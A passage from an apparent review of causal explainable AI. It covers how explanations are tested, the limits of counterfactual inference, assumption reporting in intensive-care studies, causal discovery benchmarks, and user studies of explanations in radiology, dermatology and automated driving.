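The third row explains several odd results from earlier sections. Covering a pedestrian with a black patch and replacing the pedestrian with the road behind are different interventions, and they can change a driving network's output by different amounts. ReX gave different explanations of the same brain scans depending on what replaced the masked parts. A model-level claim should therefore state exactly what replaced the original content. For generated scans, it also needs the checks on composition and effectiveness.

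Researchers can rerun a network, but they still do not agree on how to test explanations of it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They write that explanations are hard to test partly because there is no ground truth, since knowing the right explanation would require knowing the model's internal reasoning. They also note that when an explanation is surprising, people cannot tell whether the network or the explanation method is at fault.

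Some explanations are easier to test without ground truth than others. Anyone can check the claim "The score falls to 0.2 if the reading rises to 95" by running the model once. A heat map can be tested only after someone specifies what its colours mean, for example how far the score should fall when the brightest tenth of the image is masked. The same map can pass under one specification and fail under another.

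### Why experiments do not settle counterfactuals

A randomised trial removes confounding, but it may not show what would have happened to a particular patient without the treatment they received. Let X be 1 if a patient takes a drug and Y be 1 if they recover. Separate fair coin flips decide X and a hidden trait U. In the no-effect model, Y = U. In the mixed-effect model, Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ.

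| Hidden trait | No-effect model: without drug, with drug | Mixed-effect model: without drug, with drug |
|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | Ill, ill | Ill, recovers |
| U = 1 | Recovers, recovers | Recovers, ill |

Under both models, half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it, so no trial that assigns the drug and counts recoveries can distinguish the models, however large it is. The models differ on what would have happened without the drug to a patient who took it and recovered. In the no-effect model, this patient has U = 1 and would have recovered anyway, while in the mixed-effect model, the patient has U = 0 and would have stayed ill.

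These two models belong to a larger family, which *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes for any two yes-or-no variables where one causes the other. Patients fall into four types: those who always recover, those who never do, those who recover only with the drug and those who recover only without it. If λ is the share who always recover, the trial's results imply that the share who never recover is also λ and that the other two types each make up ½ − λ. The chance that a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug is λ/½, or 2λ, which can be anything from 0 to 1 because λ can be anything from 0 to ½.

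A large average effect narrows the range. If 90 per cent of patients recover with the drug and 10 per cent without it, at most 10 per cent would recover either way. The chance that a treated patient who recovered did so because of the drug is then between 89 and 100 per cent. Assuming that the drug never harms anyone can narrow the range further. In the coin example, this assumption leaves only the no-effect model, but the trial itself provides no evidence for it.

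*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains that each patient either takes a drug or does not, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. But a tester can observe both outcomes for a network by running it on the same input with and without a change, holding fixed any random numbers it uses. Counterfactuals about how the network would respond to a changed input can therefore be tested directly.

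This matters for the deep structural causal models that redraw brain scans. In the earlier example, the equation V = 1,400 − 4·age + u placed a 60-year-old's brain volume 20 ml above the average for that age and kept it 20 ml above average at 80, giving 1,100 ml. Another equation could reverse the sign of u after the age of 70, giving this patient 1,060 ml at 80. If u is symmetrically distributed around zero, both equations fit data with one scan per person equally well. Repeated scans of the same people would provide strong evidence against the reversal, but with only one scan per person, it is ruled out only by the model designers' assumption.

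The coin example is typical. Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem covers almost all causal models, in the probability-theory sense of "almost all", and they quote an adage for the general result, "no causes-in, no causes-out". In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) use a different method to prove a similar result, that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only for a "meager" set of SCMs, meaning one that is negligible in a precise mathematical sense.

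### How often researchers state their assumptions

Smit and colleagues examined how carefully intensive-care researchers report the assumptions behind their conclusions. They screened 2,184 titles and included 79 studies, published between 2005 and 2023, of treatments that can change during a patient's stay. These studies estimate treatment effects rather than explain networks, so they are evidence about standards in causal research on hospital records, not in XAI.

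Only seven of the 79 studies (9 per cent) mentioned or checked all three assumptions of no unmeasured confounding, positivity and consistency. Twenty-five did not mention unmeasured confounding in any form, 34 mentioned the assumption without checking it, and 20 also tried to check it. Fifty-four did not mention positivity, and 70 did not mention consistency. Some researchers were more careful than their wording suggests, since 11 of the 20 studies that checked for positivity problems did not use the term.

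The reviewers also compared each study with its target trial, the randomised trial that would have answered the same question. Describing such a trial means stating who is eligible, which treatments to compare, how long to follow patients, what outcome to measure and how to analyse the results. Thirty studies (38 per cent) reported all five parts in full. Nearly all gave the eligibility rules and the outcome, but 33 gave an incomplete analysis plan or none.

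A study can state an assumption that is false or omit one that is true, so these figures do not show how many conclusions are wrong. Smit and colleagues think consistency is often plausible in intensive care but that violations of the other two assumptions are more likely. They did not judge whether the assumptions held in each study, because that would have required expert knowledge of every treatment.

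Confounding can arise when a treatment affects a measurement that then influences later treatment. For example, a drug that raises blood pressure on Monday affects Tuesday's reading, which affects whether doctors continue the drug. If an ordinary regression adjusts for Tuesday's reading, it removes part of the effect of Monday's dose, but if it doesn't adjust, the reading confounds the effect of Tuesday's dose. Techniques called G methods handle both problems. Seventeen studies reported estimates with and without this correction. The correction reversed the direction of the effect in three, moved it further from zero in two and closer to zero in eight, and made little difference in four.

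Thirty-one of the 79 studies used reinforcement learning, and they mentioned the assumptions less often than the other studies did. A controller trained in a simulator chooses its own actions, but an algorithm trained on hospital records learns from actions that doctors chose, often for reasons missing from the records. A study that uses such an algorithm therefore needs the same assumptions as any other study of those records.

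### Refutation tests and sensitivity analysis

A refutation test changes the data or the analysis in a way that should have a known effect on the estimate. If the effect is different, something is wrong. Suppose an analyst concludes from insurance records that switching on the wipers makes cars skid. Three common tests would go as follows.

1. Replace the recorded wiper use with coin flips. The estimated effect should vanish, and it does.
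2. Add a column of random numbers as an extra confounder. The estimate should stay the same, and it does.
3. Repeat the analysis on a random 80 per cent of the records. The estimate should hardly move, and it doesn't.

The conclusion passes all three tests but is still false, because rain causes both the wiper use and the skids, and none of the tests involves the rain. The tests can reveal programming errors, unstable estimates and results that depend on a few unusual records. The study of short-sighted schoolchildren included a test like the one with coin flips.

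A more revealing test uses a negative control, here an outcome that rain can affect but wipers cannot, such as umbrella sales near the road. If wiper use appears to raise umbrella sales, the analysis has a confounder. If it does not, the analyst has ruled out only confounders that also influence umbrella sales, which would not include a driver's fatigue.

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose patients who received a drug died twice as often as patients who looked similar but did not receive it. Perhaps the treated patients were more severely ill in a way nobody recorded. If severe illness multiplies the risk of death by r and affects a share p₁ of treated patients and p₀ of untreated ones, then a harmless drug would appear to multiply the risk by

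[1 + (r − 1)·p₁] / [1 + (r − 1)·p₀]

With p₁ = 0.75 and p₀ = 0.25, severe illness that doubles the risk would by itself produce an apparent ratio of 1.4. The drug's real ratio would then be about 1.43, assuming the drug raises the risk equally for everyone. Illness that multiplies the risk by five would produce a ratio of 2, which accounts for the whole result. The formula cannot show whether such an illness exists, but clinicians can judge whether an unrecorded illness with so large an effect, and so unevenly spread, is believable. Eight of the 79 intensive-care studies included a bias analysis.

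Sensitivity analysis can also be applied to explanations that combine a network with a causal model. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, recommends using it to measure how stable an explanation is when the causal model changes slightly. The infected patient had a blood pressure of 82, and the causal model assumed that infection lowers pressure by 20. Without the infection, the pressure would have been 82 plus the amount that infection lowers it. The network's score drops to 0.2 at a pressure of 90 or more, so the explanation that the infection caused the high score holds if infection lowers this patient's pressure by at least 8. The estimate of 20 could therefore be too high by up to 12 without affecting the explanation. But varying this number would not reveal an error in the arrow from infection to blood pressure, for example if something else had caused both the infection and the low pressure.

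### Testing a learned graph

Many of the industrial and medical studies learned their graph from data. Karimi lists several reasons why this can fail even with well-designed algorithms.

A causal discovery algorithm can go wrong when two variables share a cause that nobody recorded. Rain leads drivers to use their wipers and also makes cars skid, so if rain is missing from the data, the algorithm may draw a causal arrow between wipers and skids. An algorithm can also go wrong if it relies on faithfulness, the assumption that variables with no statistical relationship have no causal one. Rain lengthens a car's stopping distance by making the road slick, and shortens it by making the driver slow down. If the two effects cancelled exactly, rain and stopping distance would be unrelated in the data, and the algorithm would wrongly remove the arrow between them.

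Even perfect observational data may fit several causal graphs. The chain valve → flow → level implies that the valve and the level are independent given the flow. So do the reversed chain and a graph in which the flow causes both of the others. Setting the flow by hand would distinguish these graphs, because it would change only the level in the original chain, only the valve in the reversed chain, and both if the flow is their common cause. The number of graphs to search also grows rapidly, from 25 graphs without loops for three variables to about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten.

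Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) warn in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* that causal graphs drawn by experts can be subjective and hard to scale up, while discovery algorithms are limited by noise and by what the data can identify. They see promise in combining discovery algorithms with language models. Any test of such a combination would need graphs that could not have been described in the language model's training data.

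Benchmarks score a learned graph against a known one, typically by counting the arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to correct the learned graph. The score's usefulness depends on where the known graph comes from.

| Source of the known graph | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invented equations | The algorithm works when its assumptions hold | Whether they hold in a real plant or hospital |
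| Detailed simulator, such as the Tennessee Eastman process | The algorithm copes with realistic feedback and delays | Whether it copes with faulty sensors and hidden causes |
| Real data with an expert's graph | The algorithm agrees with the expert | Whether the expert is right |
| Real data with deliberate interventions | The algorithm predicts what those interventions did | Whether it would predict others |

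Invented equations can make a benchmark too easy in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose each variable in a chain of three equals the one before it plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The variances are then 1, 2 and 3, so an algorithm could find the causal order by sorting the variables by variance. Measuring only the first variable in grams instead of kilograms would give it the largest variance, and the sorting would fail. Performance can also be much worse on real systems than on simulated ones, as it was for the attack detector AERCA on the SWaT water plant.

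Counting wrong arrows can also hide how much each error matters. In the valve example, a graph that reverses valve → flow has one error, and so does a graph that omits level → temperature. With the reversed arrow, the method would treat the stuck valve as a consequence of the abnormal flow, and the operator would look for the fault in the wrong place. With the missing arrow, the method would still find the valve, although it might list the temperature as a second fault. A better benchmark for explanation would compare the predicted effects of interventions with the real ones.

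### Whether explanation needs a causal model at all

Chou and colleagues take up the argument that a machine can reach human-level explainability only if people can understand its explanations in causal terms, a property called causability. They see counterfactual explanations as a promising way to achieve it, so they are concerned that existing algorithms lack a basis in causal theory.

The interventionist account of causation, associated with the philosopher James Woodward, partly addresses their concern. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* summarises this account as treating causal claims as claims about what happens under interventions. By that standard, a counterfactual explanation always identifies an input, or a group of inputs acting together, that causes the output, even without a causal model of the patient.

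An explanation that gives only the smallest change that would reverse a decision may leave out other causes. For example, a network might offer an intensive-care bed to anyone who has a blood pressure below 90 or private insurance, and refuse one to an uninsured patient with a pressure of 91. The patient's family would be told, correctly, that a reading of 89 would have reversed the decision, but not that private insurance would have too. One cause may be enough for someone who only wants a different result, but someone who wants to contest the decision needs all of them. Finding them all means testing inputs singly and in combination, and 20 inputs have about a million combinations.

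Karimi makes the strongest claim for causal models, arguing that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". In his view, researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the ground truth, which is the causal model of the system in question. He sorts explainable AI into six questions, two about what generates the data, two about how the model works, and two about why the model made one decision and not another. These correspond to Pearl's seeing, doing and imagining.

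He then offers two theorems. The sufficiency theorem is that anyone with the true SCM can answer all six questions, as long as the causes form no loops, there are no unmeasured confounders and the background variables are well defined. The necessity theorem is that anyone using an SCM that differs from the true one in any equation, or in its noise, will get at least one of the six wrong.

The necessity theorem follows almost immediately from its premises. Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true SCM gives, and assumes that any two different SCMs give different answers to at least one of the six questions. A wrong SCM must therefore give a wrong answer to at least one of them. He denies that this is a tautology and compares the true SCM to the best possible classifier, which is a useful standard even though nobody has it. It is reasonable to treat the true SCM as an ideal in this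 way, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular question requires it. In the coin example, both models give the right answer about the drug's average effect, so a health service could use either to decide whether to buy the drug.

The sufficiency theorem has a different weakness when the system is the network itself. The network's own equations are its SCM, so the SCM is already available, yet people still call networks black boxes. Karimi recognises this, describing work on the internal mechanisms of networks as successful causal discovery that does not scale to human comprehension. He says that even a perfect SCM of pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts that people use. In that case, the causal model is known but a good summary of it is missing.

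He also concedes that correlational explanations, such as saliency maps, may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal grounding an explanation needs depends on what its user wants to do. This brings him much closer to his opponents. A radiographer who notices that a heat map highlights a metal token learns something useful without a causal model, although covering the token and rerunning the network would give better evidence. A doctor choosing a treatment, however, needs a causal model of the patient.

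Karimi argues that even approximate causal models give more robust explanations for high-stakes decisions, because a change of setting usually alters one mechanism and leaves the rest intact. Binkyte and colleagues also expect causal models to stay reliable across settings, and to ease conflicts between accuracy, fairness and privacy. Both works are position papers, and neither tests the robustness claim on a deployed system. The intensive-care network cDEEP predicted outcomes for older patients better with all its variables than with only those it had selected as causes, which is limited evidence against a simple version of that claim.

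Binkyte and colleagues also discuss whether large models will learn causal structure by themselves if their training data are varied enough. They say that nobody can guarantee or control this. If it did happen, an outsider would still need to intervene on the model to find out what structure it had learned.

Karimi raises another objection to his own view: SCMs may be a poor match for how people reason. People think in terms of objects and forces, and ask questions such as "What if this object hadn't been there?", which he considers hard to express in an SCM. The crash studies expressed this question by giving each obstacle a variable for whether it was present. "What if the other driver had behaved reasonably?" is harder to express, because someone must first decide what reasonable driving would have been.

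## Whether the explanations help the people who use them

A correct causal explanation can still be useless or misleading to the person who receives it. For example, a doctor may read that a blood pressure of 95 would have lowered the infected patient's risk score to 0.2. The doctor may learn nothing about the infection from this, or may wrongly conclude that raising the patient's blood pressure would cure it.

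*Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) defines causability as how effective, efficient and satisfying an explanation is in giving an expert the causal understanding that a particular use requires. The idea comes from usability, which depends on who is using a product and what for. A heat map that works well for a programmer may therefore work badly for a doctor.

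In their terms, a system is explainable if it shows which parts of its input or workings contributed to an output, whether or not anyone understands the result. Measuring the causability of a machine's explanation is harder. They argue that either the system must be based on a causal model, as few are, or its workings must be translated into a model that the expert understands. The expert is also an imperfect standard, since people cannot always explain their own decisions.

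### Liking, trusting, understanding and deciding

An explanation may appeal to people, increase their trust in the system, improve their understanding of it, or help them make better decisions. Researchers often measure one of these effects and draw conclusions about another. In an invented example, a doctor reviews 100 alarms from a network, half of them false, and accepts or rejects each one.

| Explanation | True alarms accepted, of 50 | False alarms accepted, of 50 | Correct decisions, of 100 |
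|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 35 | 50 |
| Persuasive | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Informative | 45 | 20 | 75 |

The persuasive explanation makes the doctor accept 90 alarms instead of 70, but ten of the extra alarms are true and ten are false, so the decisions are no better. This explanation would still do best in a survey of trust, because the doctor accepts more alarms.

Asking people whether they understand a network also differs from testing whether they do. A test might ask them to predict the output for a new case, or to say how the output would change if one input changed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which compares six kinds of explanation with no explanation in a study of 286 people, notes that researchers have no standard measure or protocol for comparing new methods. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found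 most XAI work relies on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

Many methods have never been tested on people. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, report that about 7 per cent of more than 100 counterfactual methods had a user test. They also asked people to edit misclassified images. Participants made larger changes than were needed to correct the label, bringing the image closer to a typical member of the other class. Counterfactual explanations usually show the smallest change that would correct the label. This may still describe the network correctly, but people may not find it a natural explanation.

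### Radiologists and edited X-rays

*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) tested whether edited X-rays help radiologists spot a classifier's mistakes. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, saw 240 X-rays in which the classifier had found one of six conditions. Half of these findings were wrong. The radiologists saw each X-ray twice, once with three heat maps and once with a short animation, which removed whatever the classifier had responded to, and a single heat map of the changes. Each time, they rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5.

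An ideal explanation would raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the animation than with the three heat maps. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) gives the figures for the two conditions that seemed to benefit most.

| Condition | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
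| All six | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | +0.23 | −0.03 |

Over all six conditions, the rise was statistically significant for correct predictions (p = 0.01) but not for wrong ones (p = 0.57). This does not establish that the animation helped the radiologists tell the two apart, because the difference between the rises could easily be chance. The difference is only 0.11 points, and a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings, treating them as independent, gives it a standard error of about 0.09.

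Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for the wrong predictions, and they write that the result raises concerns about overconfidence. But some of those predictions may have been counted as wrong because of mistaken labels. Judging by the initials, one of the two radiologists also co-wrote the paper.

The radiologists' comments are more encouraging than the ratings. The classifier sometimes mistook a port (a device implanted under the skin for giving drugs) for a mass, and the animation made this obvious by shrinking the port. One radiologist also came to believe that the classifier was detecting collapsed lungs from the chest tube, the same shortcut as in the earlier invented example. The heat maps were consistent with this, since they barely overlapped with experts' outlines of the collapse. Running the classifier on scans with and without the tube would have shown whether the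 radiologist was right.

Singla and colleagues (2023) showed twelve radiology residents six X-rays, each with a classifier's assessment of whether the heart was enlarged. The residents saw each assessment first without an explanation and then, in random order, with a heat map, with a video from an image generator called CycleGAN, and with a video made by the researchers' own counterfactual method. To measure understanding, the researchers asked the residents to rate their agreement with the statement that they understood how the system had reached its assessment.

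| Explanation | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.14 |
| Heat map | 3.31 |
| CycleGAN video | 3.24 |
| Researchers' counterfactual video | 3.72 |

Only the counterfactual video scored significantly higher than no explanation (p = 0.018), and it did not score significantly higher than the heat map. The version without an explanation always came first, so some of the improvement may reflect growing familiarity with each case.

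According to the paper's text, respondents chose the counterfactual video as the most helpful explanation in 57 per cent of answers, but a table gives 24 per cent. The higher figure is probably right, because respondents had to choose one explanation in each answer, yet the table's four shares add up to only 63 per cent.

Realism was a poor guide to an explanation's quality. The residents rated CycleGAN's pictures above those from the researchers' method, both for looking like real chest X-rays (4.55 against 4.24) and for looking like the original patient (4.51 against 4.14). But for enlarged hearts, CycleGAN's edits changed the classifier's prediction only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the researchers' method. Some of CycleGAN's pictures looked like the same patient because it had changed almost nothing in them.

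The same caution applies to studies in which experts grade the images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025), ophthalmologists and AI researchers graded edited pictures of the retina and found them realistic. Realism makes an edited image easier to read, but it does not show that a doctor would correctly understand the classifier from it.

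*GANterfactual* measures several outcomes separately in people without medical training. Compared with heat maps from LIME and another common method, counterfactual images gave participants significantly better mental models of the classifier, as well as more satisfaction and trust. However, a person can understand a classifier better and still be unable to tell when to overrule it.

### Dermatologists as auditors

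DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, asked two dermatologists to use edited images to examine classifiers rather than patients. The five classifiers distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes. For each photograph and each classifier, a generator produced one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. The dermatologists recorded how the versions differed without knowing which was which. They covered 92 ordinary photographs and 100 taken through a magnifying instrument.

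All five classifiers responded to how dark the lesion was, usually in the same direction as a dermatologist would. Some also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin or an overall pink tint in the picture. Darker surrounding skin made the classifiers more likely to predict cancer, and this was most noticeable in one trained only on pictures of light skin. The generators could not separate skin tone from lighting, so either or both may have caused this effect.

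The researchers then tested one of these observations without the generator by shifting the colour of 20,260 images and running the classifiers again. Making images pinker shifted the predictions of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards benign and those of another, Scanoma, towards malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. This is better evidence of understanding than any rating, because the experts' reading of the explanations correctly predicted how the networks would respond to a new intervention. The test covered only colour, which the researchers chose because they could change it cleanly.

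The dermatologists needed about half an hour for every 20 pairs. At that rate, 960 pairs take each of them about 24 hours, which is reasonable for an audit before a product goes on sale but impossible during an appointment. The audit also does not show whether a dermatologist who saw such images for one patient would make a better diagnosis.

### Passengers, robots and wrong advice

CEMA uses short sentences to answer passengers' questions about an automated car's choices. It simulates alternative versions of the scene and reports which factors, such as a slower vehicle ahead, made a difference to the car's choice. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes two surveys about these answers. The surveys are evidence about what passengers accept, but not about explaining deep networks, because the planner that CEMA explained chooses its actions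 by searching through possible futures and is not an end-to-end network.

In the first survey, 54 people watched animations of four driving scenes and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 people rated ten explanations per scene, drawn at random from 25 of the best human ones and five of CEMA's. Participants rated CEMA's explanations 0.22 points higher than the human ones on a five-point scale when all the explanations looked alike, but there was no significant difference when CEMA's were in bold.

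Half the participants answered questions about trust before rating the explanations and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. But on average fewer than two of the ten explanations each participant saw per scene came from CEMA, so this difference does not isolate the effect of CEMA's explanations. Participants who rated CEMA's explanations more highly also trusted automated cars more, but someone who already likes the technology may well rate both highly. The surveys did not test whether participants could predict the car's next move or knew when to take over the driving.

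The form of an explanation can matter as much as its content. *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* (Taschdjian, 2020) compared contrastive, causal and example-based explanations in an imagined encounter between a person and a robot. According to Carloni and colleagues, participants in this pilot study preferred causal explanations as charts but liked them least as text. People may therefore prefer a less informative explanation that is presented well to a causal one that is presented badly.

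People also differ in which explanations they prefer. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability*, found significant differences between types of explanation, both in how participants ranked them and in how far participants followed incorrect advice. Some participants had strong preferences that differed from the majority's. The researchers recommend personalising explanations, but for a doctor or driver, the effect on following incorrect advice matters more than preference. A designer who gives each user their preferred explanation should also check that it does not make them more likely to follow incorrect advice.

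### Mistaking the network's reasons for the patient's

CHAI lists mistaken causal inferences, like the one in its sepsis example, as one argument that explanations may do harm in healthcare. It is fairly optimistic about this risk, arguing that clinicians are used to subtle distinctions and can judge explanations for themselves once they know the danger. That is plausible for a doctor with time to think, but CHAI's post gives no experimental evidence for it.

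The residents' comments in the study by Singla and colleagues suggest that people also mistake medical reasoning for the network's reasoning. In 23 of the 72 responses given without seeing an explanation, residents either based their understanding on the fact that the classifier was right or assumed that it had reasoned as they would. Some assumed, without evidence, that it had compared the width of the heart with the width of the chest, because a radiologist would judge the case that way.

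None of the studies described above measured how often clinicians mistake a model-level cause for a world-level one. A study could measure this by asking clinicians what would happen to the risk score if the network received a pressure of 95, and what would happen to the infection if a drug raised the infected patient's real pressure to 95. The score would fall to 0.2, but the infection would remain. A clinician who expected the infection to clear would have confused the two kinds of cause. Asking one group with the explanation and another without it would show whether the explanation caused the confusion.

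### Outside the laboratory

The participants in these studies were doctors and members of the public, so their answers may be a poor guide to how control-room operators would react during an alarm flood. A trial with operators could use the stuck valve example, showing one group a ranking with the temperature at the top and the other a causal graph that leads back to the valve. Recording which device each operator went to first, and how long it took, would measure decisions directly. The trial should include cases where the graph is wrong, since an operator who trusts a neat diagram might keep looking in the wrong place.

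There is little evidence that anyone uses these explanations in practice. Two of the classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were publicly available smartphone apps. A third was an older version of a product with the CE mark, which allows its sale in Europe. But the researchers produced the explanations, which the apps did not show to users. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) reported that the American regulator had not approved any image-based model for dermatology, although Europe had approved some.

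The driving experiments used recorded scenes and simulators. The industrial experiments used records from a working turbine and a working blast furnace, which is closer to real use but does not show that operators acted on the results. None of this work documents a causal explanation method built into a cleared medical device, a production car or the routine running of a plant. Companies may use such methods internally without publishing their work.

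The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. It also gives people significantly affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not require this explanation to be causal. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
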